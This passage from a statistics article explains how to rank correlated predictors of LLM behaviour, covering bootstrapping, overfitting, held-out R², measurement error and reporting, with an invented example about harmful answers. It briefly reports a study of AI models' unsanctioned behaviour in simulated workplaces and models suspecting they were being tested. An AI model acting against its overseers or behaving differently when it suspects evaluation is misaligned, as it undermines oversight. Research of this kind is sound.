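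Like complete dominance, the parts depend on which predictors are in the regression. Adding C to the analysts' regression splits each of their three parts in two. The .091 unique to A becomes .120 and −.029, the .033 unique to B becomes .002 and .031, and the shared .269 becomes .162 and .108. There is also a new part unique to C, .050.

Grouping the predictors helps here, as it does in dominance analysis. A lab with ten measurements could put those made inside the model in one group and those describing the training in another, and report three numbers instead of 1,023. In the invented example, with B and C as the training group, the internal shift uniquely explains .120 of the variance, the training group uniquely explains .083, and either could explain another .240.

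## Sampling error, overfitting and noisy predictors

All the methods above start from the all-subsets table, which has so far been treated as exact in the invented example. A real lab has a limited number of models, fits regressions that pick up some noise, and measures its predictors imperfectly. Any of these problems can make the wrong predictor rank first, however the analyst handles entry order.

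### Bootstrapping the rankings

A bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new datasets from the original one. The analyst picks cases at random, putting each back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the whole all-subsets table and the rankings, repeats the process at least 1,000 times, and reports how often each ranking recurs.

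Every R² in a table has to come from the same resample, because the errors in different R²s tend to rise and fall together. With 400 models, the 95% interval for A's first-in R² would run from about .28 to .44 and B's from about .23 to .38. A would have the higher R² in about 95% of samples, even though the overlap suggests that the data can't separate them.

Suppose the correlations in the invented example were the truth, and many labs each studied a fresh sample of models. If the variables were normally distributed, the labs would reach the example's conclusions roughly this often:

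| Conclusion | 100 models | 400 models |
|---|---|---|
| A completely dominates B | 79% | 95% |
| A has a larger Shapley share than B | 92% | over 99% |
| B has a larger Shapley share than C | 80% | 96% |
| Neither B nor C completely dominates the other | 87% | over 99% |

The documentation of *dominanceanalysis* bootstraps its survey of clerical workers, using 100 resamples for illustration. Learning has a larger general dominance value than raises in the original data and in 68% of resamples. Learning also completely dominates raises in the original data, but does so in only 32% of resamples, with 7% showing the reverse and 61% undecided. Noise in just one of the 16 comparisons can leave the pair undecided, so the low figure doesn't refute the original result. Even if the original data matched the population exactly, most studies of the same size would miss the complete dominance.

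The recurrence rate describes stability and shouldn't be read as a p-value. Azen compared four methods for inferring dominance and found that the one based on the probability of dominance detected it too readily. Intervals for Shapley shares seem to err in the other direction. Coleman cites simulations by Grömping in which bootstrap intervals were too wide.

### What to resample

An ordinary bootstrap assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 400 fine-tuned models come from only 20 base models. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model probably resemble each other, and a predictor such as base model size has at most 20 different values. Resampling the fine-tuned models would treat those 20 values as 400 independent ones and make the rankings look much more stable than they are. The analyst should instead use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples base models and keeps all the fine-tuned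 versions of each one together.

Runs that differ only in their training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples, also belong in one cluster because they are near-copies. If every model answers the same prompts, each answer belongs to both a model and a prompt. An analyst should then resample prompts to generalise to new prompts, models to generalise to new models, and both to generalise to both. No bootstrap helps much with only four or five model families, because so few families provide little evidence about a new one.

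Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, applied a cluster bootstrap to a ranking of eight language models by how consistently they recovered a prompt's structure when asked repeatedly. Each replicate drew one set of prompts, scored every model on that set and ranked them again. The two least consistent models kept their places in 99% and 86% of replicates, the middle four in 27–48%, and the top two in 68%. The first-place model had usable results for only three prompts.

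Sarkar also found that switching between two equally defensible rules for merging repeated measurements changed four of the eight rows. A bootstrap that applies the same rule in every replicate can't reveal this instability, so the analyst has to rerun the analysis under each rule.

### The advantage of large blocks

Adding a predictor never lowers in-sample R², which is calculated on the same cases used to fit the regression, because the new predictor's coefficient could always be set to zero. A nonzero coefficient nearly always reduces the errors, if only by chance.

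A large block of useless predictors can gain a lot this way, even though each one gains little. On average, *k* predictors unrelated to the outcome have a joint in-sample R² of *k*/(*n* − 1). With 400 models, a block of 150 meaningless features would explain about 38% of the variation, slightly more than the internal shift explains alone in the example. Averaging over orders of entry doesn't remove this advantage, because the block fits noise in every position. The UK AI Security Institute's Shapley split has a milder form of the same problem, since its non-strategic group has more coefficients.

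Adjusted R² subtracts the gain that chance alone would produce:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

Adjusted R² averages zero for a useless block of any size. It rises when a new predictor's F-statistic exceeds 1. Information criteria are stricter. AIC requires the new predictor to improve its measure of fit by at least 2, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires an improvement of at least the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 6 for 400 cases. When B enters after A and C with 400 models, its F-statistic and its improvement in fit are both about 1.2. Adding B would therefore raise adjusted R² but worsen AIC and BIC. Neither AIC nor BIC is a share of variance, so they are better suited to choosing between regressions than to dividing up credit.

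All three corrections count only the predictors in the regression, not those the analyst tried and discarded. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 meaningless, unrelated directions in the activations of 100 models and keeps the best one. That direction would typically explain about 11% of the variation, but the corrections would adjust for only one predictor.

### Held-out R²

Scoring predictions on new cases avoids counting parameters. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, define held-out R² as

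$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} = 1 - \frac{MSE_{\text{model}}}{MSE_{\text{mean}}},$$

where MSE is the average squared error on the new cases and the comparison is with guessing the average of the training cases every time. A regression that does worse than this guess has a negative R².

To get such a score without collecting more data, analysts generally use cross-validation. They split the cases into several parts, fit the regression on all but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. As with the bootstrap, clusters have to stay whole, so all the fine-tuned versions of one base model should be in the same part. Any search for the best direction has to be repeated within each set of training cases, or chance will still inflate the score.

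Adding a predictor can lower held-out R² because error in estimating its coefficient makes new predictions less accurate. If the predictor carries little information, this loss is larger than the gain from including it. In the invented example, B truly adds .002 after A and C, but adding it improves held-out predictions on average only when the regression is fitted to about 340 models or more. With 100 models, B's held-out contribution would average about −.004.

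Jiang and colleagues note that adding a predictor can't lower R² in the whole population, so a true Shapley share can't be negative. A negative share on held-out data is therefore a sign of estimation error.

With large blocks, the same error can imitate suppression. Suppose an analyst has A and a block of 50 meaningless features, fits ordinary regressions to 400 models and scores them on new ones. The average results would be:

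| Predictors | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| A | .36 |
| Block | −.14 |
| A and block | .27 |

A appears to contribute .41 after the block (.27 plus .14) but only .36 alone, so the shared part is about −.05. An analyst who interpreted these figures as suppression would look for a relation between A and the block that doesn't exist.

Some researchers replace negative scores with zero. Feghhi and colleagues did so before averaging over many brain locations, so that a few noisy locations wouldn't dominate, and Shimizu and colleagues did so because a negative variance has no interpretation. This biases the average upward. If a useless predictor's scores scatter around zero, replacing the negative ones with zero makes their average positive.

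Useless features may even score below zero. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) measured accuracy by pooling the held-out predictions from all the parts and correlating them with the actual responses. When the features carry no signal, the regression predicts something close to the average of its training cases. That average is slightly higher when the held-out cases are lower, so the pooled correlation tends to be negative.

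Bootstrapping a cross-validated score can put copies of the same case in both the training and test sets. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, avoided this leak when predicting people's brain responses to 10,000 photographs. They resampled only the finished predictions, using the same photographs for every regression in a comparison, but the resulting intervals leave out the uncertainty from fitting the regressions.

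Held-out R² also differs slightly from adjusted R² because it measures how well a regression predicts when fitted to a dataset of this size. A large block with real information spread thinly over many features may predict poorly with 400 models and well with 4,000, so its ranking against a single predictor can change with more data.

### Tuning the penalty for each subset

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients by penalising large ones. According to *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022), the best penalty strength for a block of predictors depends on the number of features in it, the correlations among them and how well they predict.

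Using the same ridge penalty for every subset of predictors can distort any method that compares subsets. For a single standardised predictor, ridge multiplies the ordinary coefficient by *n*/(*n* + λ), where λ is the penalty strength. Suppose an analyst with 400 models chooses λ = 400 because it works best with a thousand activation features, then reuses it for the internal shift alone. The coefficient is halved and the R² drops from .36 to .27. The analyst would then credit the missing .09 to whatever is added next. Choosing the penalty separately for each subset, using only the training cases, prevents this.

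*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) tuned its penalties this way when predicting brain activity from a block of about 6,700 meaning-related features of a language model. It also compared the block with ten randomly chosen sets of the same number of features. This is a good general check on the effect of block size, because if random features predict equally well, the block's advantage can't come from its content.

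Fitting a small block and a large one jointly is also difficult because ordinary ridge regression applies the same penalty to both. Feghhi and colleagues point out that it can be biased against using the small block. Banded ridge regression gives each block its own penalty. In simulations by Dupré la Tour and colleagues, ordinary ridge overfitted blocks that carried no information, while banded ridge learned to exclude them.

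However, banded ridge makes the division of credit somewhat arbitrary again. When two blocks are identical, it may use the first, the second or both, with about the same accuracy. Dupré la Tour and colleagues acknowledge that the division can then depend on minor details such as the starting values of the search. An analyst who judges importance from a single joint regression could therefore find a different block most important on a second run. Comparing the R²s of separate subsets is less affected, because the total accuracy barely changes.

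### A by-product that outranks the cause

More data and careful validation reduce the problems above. They don't help when a predictor is a noisy measure of what it stands for.

A new invented case uses the same labels. The harmfulness of the training data (B) is the only cause of the models' harmful answers (Y), and the two correlate at .60. The internal shift (A) is a by-product that correlates at .80 with B and has no effect on Y. The lab measures A exactly, but its score for B has a reliability of .50, meaning that half the variance in that score comes from B and half from random error.

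Because A is related to Y only through B, their correlation is .80 × .60, or .48. Random error shrinks each of the measured B's correlations by the square root of its reliability, which is about .71. Its correlation with Y falls from .60 to .424, and its correlation with A falls from .80 to .566. The formula for two predictors then gives

$$R^2(AB) = \frac{.2304 + .1800 - 2(.48)(.424)(.566)}{1 - .32} = \frac{.18}{.68} = .265.$$

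| | A (by-product) | B (cause, measured with error) |
|---|---|---|
| First-in R² | .230 | .180 |
| Last-in R² | .085 | .034 |
| Shapley share | .158 | .107 |

A comes out ahead in every row. With a perfect measure of B, B would explain .360 and A would add nothing.

This happens because A correlates with the true harmfulness of the data at .80, while the lab's own score correlates with it at only .71. In general, an exactly measured by-product has the larger R² whenever its squared correlation with the true cause (here .64) is higher than the reliability of the cause's measure (here .50), however strongly the cause affects Y.

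Averaging over orders can't correct this error, because both orders use the same three correlations, which already contain it. A adds more than B both when entered first and when entered second, so its average is also larger. Dominance analysis and commonality analysis start from the same R²s, so they have the same error. Entering B first, in line with the causal diagram, gives B the larger increment but still credits A with .085 that belongs to B.

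That false contribution would also look highly significant, with an F-statistic of about 46 for 400 models. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation between them from .49 to about zero. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, reduced it only to .33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths even after controlling for the ratings.

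Larger samples make such errors more frequent because the leftover correlation is easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly show that a predictor adds something. With 3,000 cases, correlations of .30 and measures with a reliability of .80, which psychologists usually consider good, the rate is 16%, and it rises to 48% at a reliability of .40.

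One remedy is to measure B more reliably. Averaging two scores of B with independent errors would raise its reliability from .50 to .67, and B alone would then explain slightly more variance than A alone (.240 versus .230). A would still add a spurious .045 when entered after B.

The other remedy is to model the error. Structural equation modelling estimates the regression together with how each measure relates to what it measures. Perrett (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, takes a similar approach for traits such as ability or motivation, and shows that the usual adjustments for them give biased effect estimates and intervals with the wrong coverage. These corrections depend on a good estimate of the error. If the lab in the example assumed a reliability of .80 for its score instead of .50, the corrected R² for B would be .225, still below A's .230.

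Error in the outcome is less dangerous. Purely random error in Y multiplies every R² in the table by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, although establishing it requires a larger sample. The ranking can change if the errors are related to a predictor. For instance, if one language model grades both the training data and the fine-tuned models' answers, its quirks affect both B and Y and inflate their correlation.

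### How reliable the measures are

A reliability of .50 is realistic when language models do the measuring. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and analysts on 13 measures, using identical instructions. The models' rankings of the transcripts correlated at .52 on average, ranging from .85 for sentiment down to .32 for integrity and .23 for a measure that only required counting specific words. If two measures are equally good and have independent errors, their correlation equals the reliability of each, so .52 is close to the .50 in the invented case.

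For some measures, the sign of the relation with stock returns depended on which model did the scoring. Averaging the scores from all seven models made the ranking of transcripts acceptably reliable for ten of the 13 measures. Newer and stronger models disagreed less, but still substantially. Agreement can also overstate how accurate the scores are, because models that share a bias will agree with each other.

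LLM judges, the language models that grade other models' answers, also introduce measurement error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) traced the sources of uncertainty in the average score on a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of it, and disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. Adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty from differences between judges. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small.

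A judge who is equally harsh on every answer shifts all the scores by a constant, which leaves the regression's R² unchanged as long as that judge grades every answer. Disagreements between judges about particular answers, however, act as noise in a predictor.

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. A probe's scores depend on the layer and the training examples, and a different choice of either might rank the models differently. This error can be easy to miss because a trained probe always gives the same score for the same activations. A lab can estimate the error by training two probes on separate halves of the examples and correlating their scores. The same check works for persona directions and for similarity to harmful text, where the lab would split the set of harmful examples.

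Nadolskis and colleagues show how much the construction of an embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's meaning) can matter. They measured how much visual features of a photograph improved predictions of brain activity when added to an embedding of the photograph's description. In brain regions that respond to places, visual features helped more when added to a ten-word caption than to a 41-word narrative. When the researchers joined four captions to match the narrative's length, the result reversed in both people studied. Most of the change came from how well the text alone predicted brain activity.

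They also cut narratives into ten-word excerpts. Averaging the embeddings of several excerpts closed about three quarters of the gap between a single excerpt and the full narrative. Less noise or wider coverage of the narrative's content could explain this, and the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, a weak measure of one predictor made another predictor look more important.

### Variance explained in multilevel models

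In the fertiliser experiment, the ranking depended on which kind of variance R² referred to. *Quantifying Explained Variance in Multilevel Models* (Rights and Sterba, 2019) sets out a framework of R² measures for these models, with separate measures for total, within-group and between-group variance (Shaw, Rights and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose 80% of the variation in harmful answers lies between fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and 20% lies between base models. A predictor that explains 90% of the variation between base models explains 18% of the total. A predictor that explains 30% of the variation between fine-tuned versions of the same base model explains 24% of the total. Either could be called the stronger predictor, depending on whether we compare the share of the total each explains or the share of the variation at its own level.

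Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, studied why language models do better in some languages than others. They report that features such as script and language family explain 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. They attribute 66.7% of all the variation in understanding scores to the identity of the model.

Explained variance can also include or exclude the group baselines. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* distinguishes marginal R², which counts only the variance explained by the predictors, from conditional R², which also counts the variance explained by the baselines. In Goodall and colleagues' study of ethnographic texts, including the baselines for each ritual nearly doubled the explained share. An increment in marginal R² therefore can't be compared with an increment in conditional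 R².

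## Choosing a method and reporting the result

Even with careful sampling and measurement, an analyst can get several figures for the same predictor. In the invented example, B (the similarity of the training data to harmful text) explains .303, .134 or .002 of the variation in harmful answers. All three figures are correct, and which one to report depends on the claim the analyst wants to make.

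### The results side by side

| | A (activation shift) | B (training data) | C (amount of training) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in R² | .360 | .303 | .160 | .82 |
| Last-in R² (unique part) | .120 | .002 | .050 | .17 |
| Shared with other predictors | .240 | .301 | .110 | – |
| Shapley share (general dominance) | .222 | .134 | .087 | .443 |
| Completely dominates | B and C | neither | neither | |

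The third row is first-in R² minus last-in R². It has no useful sum, because the same variance appears under more than one predictor.

A comes first on first-in R², last-in R² and the Shapley share, and it completely dominates both rivals. The trouble is with B and C. B is ahead on first-in R² and the Shapley share, C is ahead on last-in R², and complete dominance leaves the pair undecided. Each method supports a different kind of sentence:

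| Sentence | What supports it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| "A adds beyond B" | ΔR² of A after B | Yes, by .091 |
| "A outpredicts B in every subset" | Complete dominance | Yes, with or without C |
| "A receives this share on average" | Shapley share | .222 of the total .443 |
| "B cannot be separated from A and C" | Unique and shared parts | Nearly true: B shares .301 of its .303 |

Hierarchical regression is enough to support a claim that a predictor adds to what the others explain. The analyst should also report the predictor's R² when it is entered first, since a reader who saw only that B adds .002 to R² when entered last might conclude that training data are unrelated to behaviour.

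Complete dominance is the strongest evidence for a ranking. *Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* (2012) says that it doesn't typically occur in real data. That seems too pessimistic, since it held for 11 of the 15 pairs of predictors in the survey of clerical workers and all three pairs in the mathematics tests that Nathans and colleagues analysed. When neither predictor in a pair completely dominates the other, as with B and C, the analyst can report where their ranking flips.

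The Shapley share suits readers who need one number per predictor and want the numbers to add up to R². It should appear next to last-in R², because B's Shapley share of .134 doesn't show that B adds almost nothing once the other two predictors are in the model. Commonality analysis is better when the predictors explain a lot together but little uniquely, and it is easiest to read with two or three groups of predictors.

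None of these methods supports a causal claim such as "A drives harmful answers". Such a claim needs a causal diagram, which may require entering the predictors in a fixed order. *Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* warns that dominance analysis is unsuitable for testing a specific hierarchical model or studying mediation.

### Several measures or few

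Nathans and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together. Their model results section has ten columns of figures for each of three predictors, and separate tables cover commonality and dominance. They worry most that researchers rely too heavily on standardised coefficients. In their data, the addition test has a coefficient of −.16 but a correlation with reasoning of only .04. This difference is a sign of suppression, which the coefficient alone wouldn't reveal.

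But two columns are enough to see that. The same test ranks first in nine of the ten columns, and some columns contain the same information on a different scale. For example, the squared structure coefficient is the share of variance in the regression's *predictions* that a predictor can account for. It equals first-in R² divided by the total R², so it always ranks the predictors in the same order as first-in R².

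Redundant columns mislead readers who compare predictors by counting the columns each one wins. In the invented example, B beats C on first-in R², the squared structure coefficient and the Shapley share. C beats B on last-in R², the standardised coefficient and the product measure, which multiplies that coefficient by the predictor's correlation with the outcome. Adding a column for general dominance would break this three-all tie in B's favour, even though general dominance is the Shapley share under another name.

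Having many measures to choose from also gives the analyst more freedom. Calculating ten measures and putting the most favourable one in the abstract is much the same as trying every order of entry and reporting the most favourable result.

*Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing* (Vanhove, 2021) argues that common remedies for correlated predictors often answer a different question from the researcher's original one. Vanhove simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases in which two predictors correlated at .98. The estimated coefficients varied widely, but they were right on average, and their confidence intervals were wide enough to reflect this variation. A researcher who wants to estimate a coefficient therefore doesn't need to replace it with another measure because the predictors are correlated.

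Vanhove also calls the consequences of a .50 correlation negligible. That is fair for coefficients, whose standard errors grow by about 15%, but not for increments. If A and B correlated at .50, B's ΔR² would be .303 if B entered first but .083 if it entered second.

A reasonable compromise is to choose one main measure that matches the claim and add a second that shows what the first could hide. If the all-subsets table is also available, readers who prefer another measure can calculate it.

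### Preventing the overlap

Avoiding shared variance between predictors is better than arguing about how to divide it. Experimenters who set the predictors themselves can do this by making them uncorrelated, so that the order of entry doesn't affect how much each one adds to the explained variance.

Even when predictors are uncorrelated, their p-values can depend on the order in which they are entered. In a made-up example from Penn State's *Multicollinearity & Other Regression Pitfalls*, the weaker of two uncorrelated predictors has a p-value of .176 alone and .017 when the stronger one is also in the regression, because the stronger one accounts for much of the otherwise unexplained variation. Testing both against the error of the full regression avoids the discrepancy.

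There are two main ways to keep predictors uncorrelated. In a balanced grid, the lab trains the same number of models at every combination of settings, which makes the correlations between the factors exactly zero. If the lab instead assigns each factor's settings independently at random, the correlations are zero only on average. Chance correlations between two factors are typically around .05 with 400 models but around .23 with 20. As shown earlier, a correlation of .20 was enough to cut B's increment by more than a third, so small experiments benefit most from a grid.

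Suppose the lab in the invented example trained its models on a grid of harmfulness (B) and amount of training (C), keeping the spread of each the same as before. Suppose also that both affect behaviour directly and through the activations (A), that all the relations are linear, and that there are no hidden common causes. Entering B and C before A would then give:

| Data | Order | ΔR² of B | ΔR² of C |
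|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | B, C | .303 | .021 |
| As collected | C, B | .163 | .160 |
| Balanced grid | Either | .236 | .030 |

B and C were almost level in one of the original orders, but on the grid B is far ahead in both. A would still explain more on the grid if it entered first (.314) than if it entered last (.130). The grid does help to justify entering A last, because the lab chose B and C before any training.

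#### What it costs

A full grid, with every combination of factor values, quickly becomes too large as factors are added. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors in their study of unsanctioned behaviour. There were about 7.4 million possible combinations, so they sampled each factor at random.

Building the simulated workplaces was the larger burden, because they found it difficult to design environments in which all 12 factors made sense and could vary independently. They consider this the biggest limit on how many essentially different environments they could study. They still had to leave out seven of the 72 pairings of a factor with a basic scenario. For example, the spam-filter scenario has no version in which the AI's goals conflict with the humans' goals.

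Control can also reduce realism. The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them to elicit it. They caution that the results may not apply to more natural settings. Some models also voiced at least a suspicion that they were being tested, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in 30% of the transcripts that the researchers scanned for this.

A balanced design can also lose its balance when data go missing. If training collapses more often in long runs on very harmful data, and the lab discards the collapsed models, B and C will be correlated among the rest. Järviniemi and colleagues lost about 6% of their samples to errors, and they checked the error messages to see whether the failures could have depended on the models' behaviour. More than 95% of the errors came from outside infrastructure, such as failures to connect to a model.

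#### When it is impossible

Researchers can't assign an activation shift or a training loss, because both arise during training. They can steer a finished model along a direction, but the steered model may differ in other ways from one that acquired the same shift in training. Labs that study models already released can't assign anything, and size, data and developer vary together across those models.

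Some predictors can't vary independently even in principle. Vanhove gives the example of predicting a text's quality from its number of words, its number of distinct words and the ratio between the two. Two texts with the same number of distinct words and the same ratio must also have the same number of words.

Vanhove quotes three general remedies from York for correlated predictors: find or create circumstances in which the predictors overlap less, collect more data, or add a variable that explains more of the outcome. More data of the same kind make the estimates more precise but do not reduce the overlap. With 4,000 models instead of 400, A and B would still share about .269 of the variance. Looking for unusual cases, such as harmful datasets that barely shift the activations, reduces the overlap but also changes the population that R² describes, so the researchers have to report how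 they chose the cases.

### The minimum report

When predictors do overlap, a paper should give readers enough to check whether its conclusion depends on the order. The following items are the minimum:

- **Correlation matrix.** It should include the outcome, and the paper should state the number of cases. For an ordinary linear regression with ten predictors, 55 correlations are enough to reproduce all 1,023 R²s. Nathans and colleagues also suggest reporting each measure's reliability, which helps readers judge whether a predictor looks weak only because it is noisy.
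- **All-subsets table.** Readers can use it to test any order. It is essential for logistic, ridge and multilevel regressions, because the correlations alone don't determine their fit. With too many predictors for a full table, first-in and last-in R² for each, plus the total, will at least show how much position can matter.
- **Order of entry and the reason for it.** Researchers should fix both before they see the data. Otherwise readers can't tell a considered order from the most flattering of several.
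- **Grouping of predictors.** The paper should explain which predictors entered together and why, because splitting one measure into several near-copies can change the Shapley shares.
- **Uncertainty of the rankings.** Intervals for individual shares don't show how often two predictors would swap places. The R package *relaimpo* can bootstrap the ranks and the differences between pairs of predictors, though BHT Berlin describes its intervals as exploratory. The paper should also state whether the analyst resampled fine-tuned models, base models or prompts.
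- **Held-out scores.** A large block of predictors can win on the fitted data by matching noise.
- **Code.** The order may be visible only there, as may the type of sums of squares and the treatment of failed runs. Naming the package isn't enough, since its defaults may change.

Researchers who use an approximation to the Shapley share should label it as one. Chang and Chen describe a dispute over one such approximation, relative weights. Some critics consider its derivation flawed and want researchers to stop using it, while Chang and Chen defend it as one of several legitimate ways to approximate general dominance. Reporting first-in and last-in R² alongside the weights gives readers figures that don't depend on who is right.

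None of this requires much work, because software already produces most of it. The R package *relaimpo* calculates first-in R², last-in R² and Shapley shares, and *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis* (Luchman, 2024) works through examples for another R package, *domir*. The tables can go in a supplement.

### Preregistration

Researchers can prove that they fixed an order in advance by preregistering it, which means depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. They then can't secretly try all six orders and report the best one. If the plan is specific enough, it also stops them from regrouping or dropping predictors after seeing the results.

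But the result still depends on the order of entry, even when that order is preregistered. If the two analysts in the original dispute had each registered their preferred order and a prediction that the first predictor would explain more, both would have confirmed their predictions and they would still disagree.

Registering a single order of entry is enough if the claim needs only that order. Cacioli's claim needed only one, because it was only about what a digit boundary explains beyond log-distance. A lab that wants to register a ranking of predictors should instead choose a measure that doesn't depend on the order, such as complete dominance, and say in advance what it will conclude if neither predictor dominates the other.

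Preregistration doesn't guarantee that the planned analysis is the best one. Järviniemi and colleagues preregistered one baseline for their Shapley split and later decided that another was fairer when data were scarce. They disclosed the change and plotted the results from both baselines. The two sets of results typically differed only slightly. Reporting both is more useful to readers than sticking to an inferior plan or changing it silently.

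### A results paragraph and its correction

Suppose the lab in the invented example has 400 models and writes:

> We used hierarchical regression to find out what drives harmful answers. The activation shift explained 36% of the variance (p < .001). Training-data similarity explained only a further 3% (p < .001) and amount of training a further 5% (p < .001). The activation shift is therefore the main driver of harmful answers, while the content of the training data matters little.

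The numbers are right, but the lab never justifies the order, and significant steps don't support a ranking. "Driver" also turns a prediction into a cause. A better version would be:

> We asked whether the activation shift (A) improves prediction beyond two measures of the training, similarity to harmful text (B) and amount of training (C), and whether any predictor completely dominates another. We registered both questions before measuring the models. For the first question, we entered B and C together before A, because both precede the change in activations. They explained .323 of the variance, and A added .120 (F(1, 396) = 85.4, p < .001). A completely dominated both B and C, and its dominance over B recurred in 95% of bootstrap resamples. B and C had no consistent ranking, because B explained more alone (.303 against .160) but C added more after A (.082 against .033). B added only .002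 after A and C, so we can't separate most of what B predicts from what A and C predict. The full regression had an R² of .443, and .43 on held-out models. We did not manipulate the activations, and harmful data may affect behaviour by changing them, so these results don't establish which predictor has the larger effect. The supplement contains the correlation matrix, the all-subsets table and the code.

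The 95% assumes that the 400 models are independent, not variants of a few base models.

The correction is much longer than the original, so in a short paper the lab could keep just one sentence in the main text: "The activation shift adds to what the training measures predict, but most of what training-data similarity predicts overlaps with the other predictors." This is less striking than naming a main driver, but it remains true whatever order the predictors are entered in.

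### Questions for a reviewer

- Does the paper claim that one predictor adds to another, or that it matters more?
- Who or what chose the order of entry, and was it before or after the results were known?
- What does each predictor explain when it enters first, and when it enters last?
- Could the researchers have varied the predictors independently?
- Would the ranking change if near-duplicate predictors entered as a group?
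- How often does the ranking recur when the analyst resamples the right units?
- Is the winning predictor simply the one that the researchers measured best?
- If the paper says "drives" or "causes", what evidence does it have besides R²?
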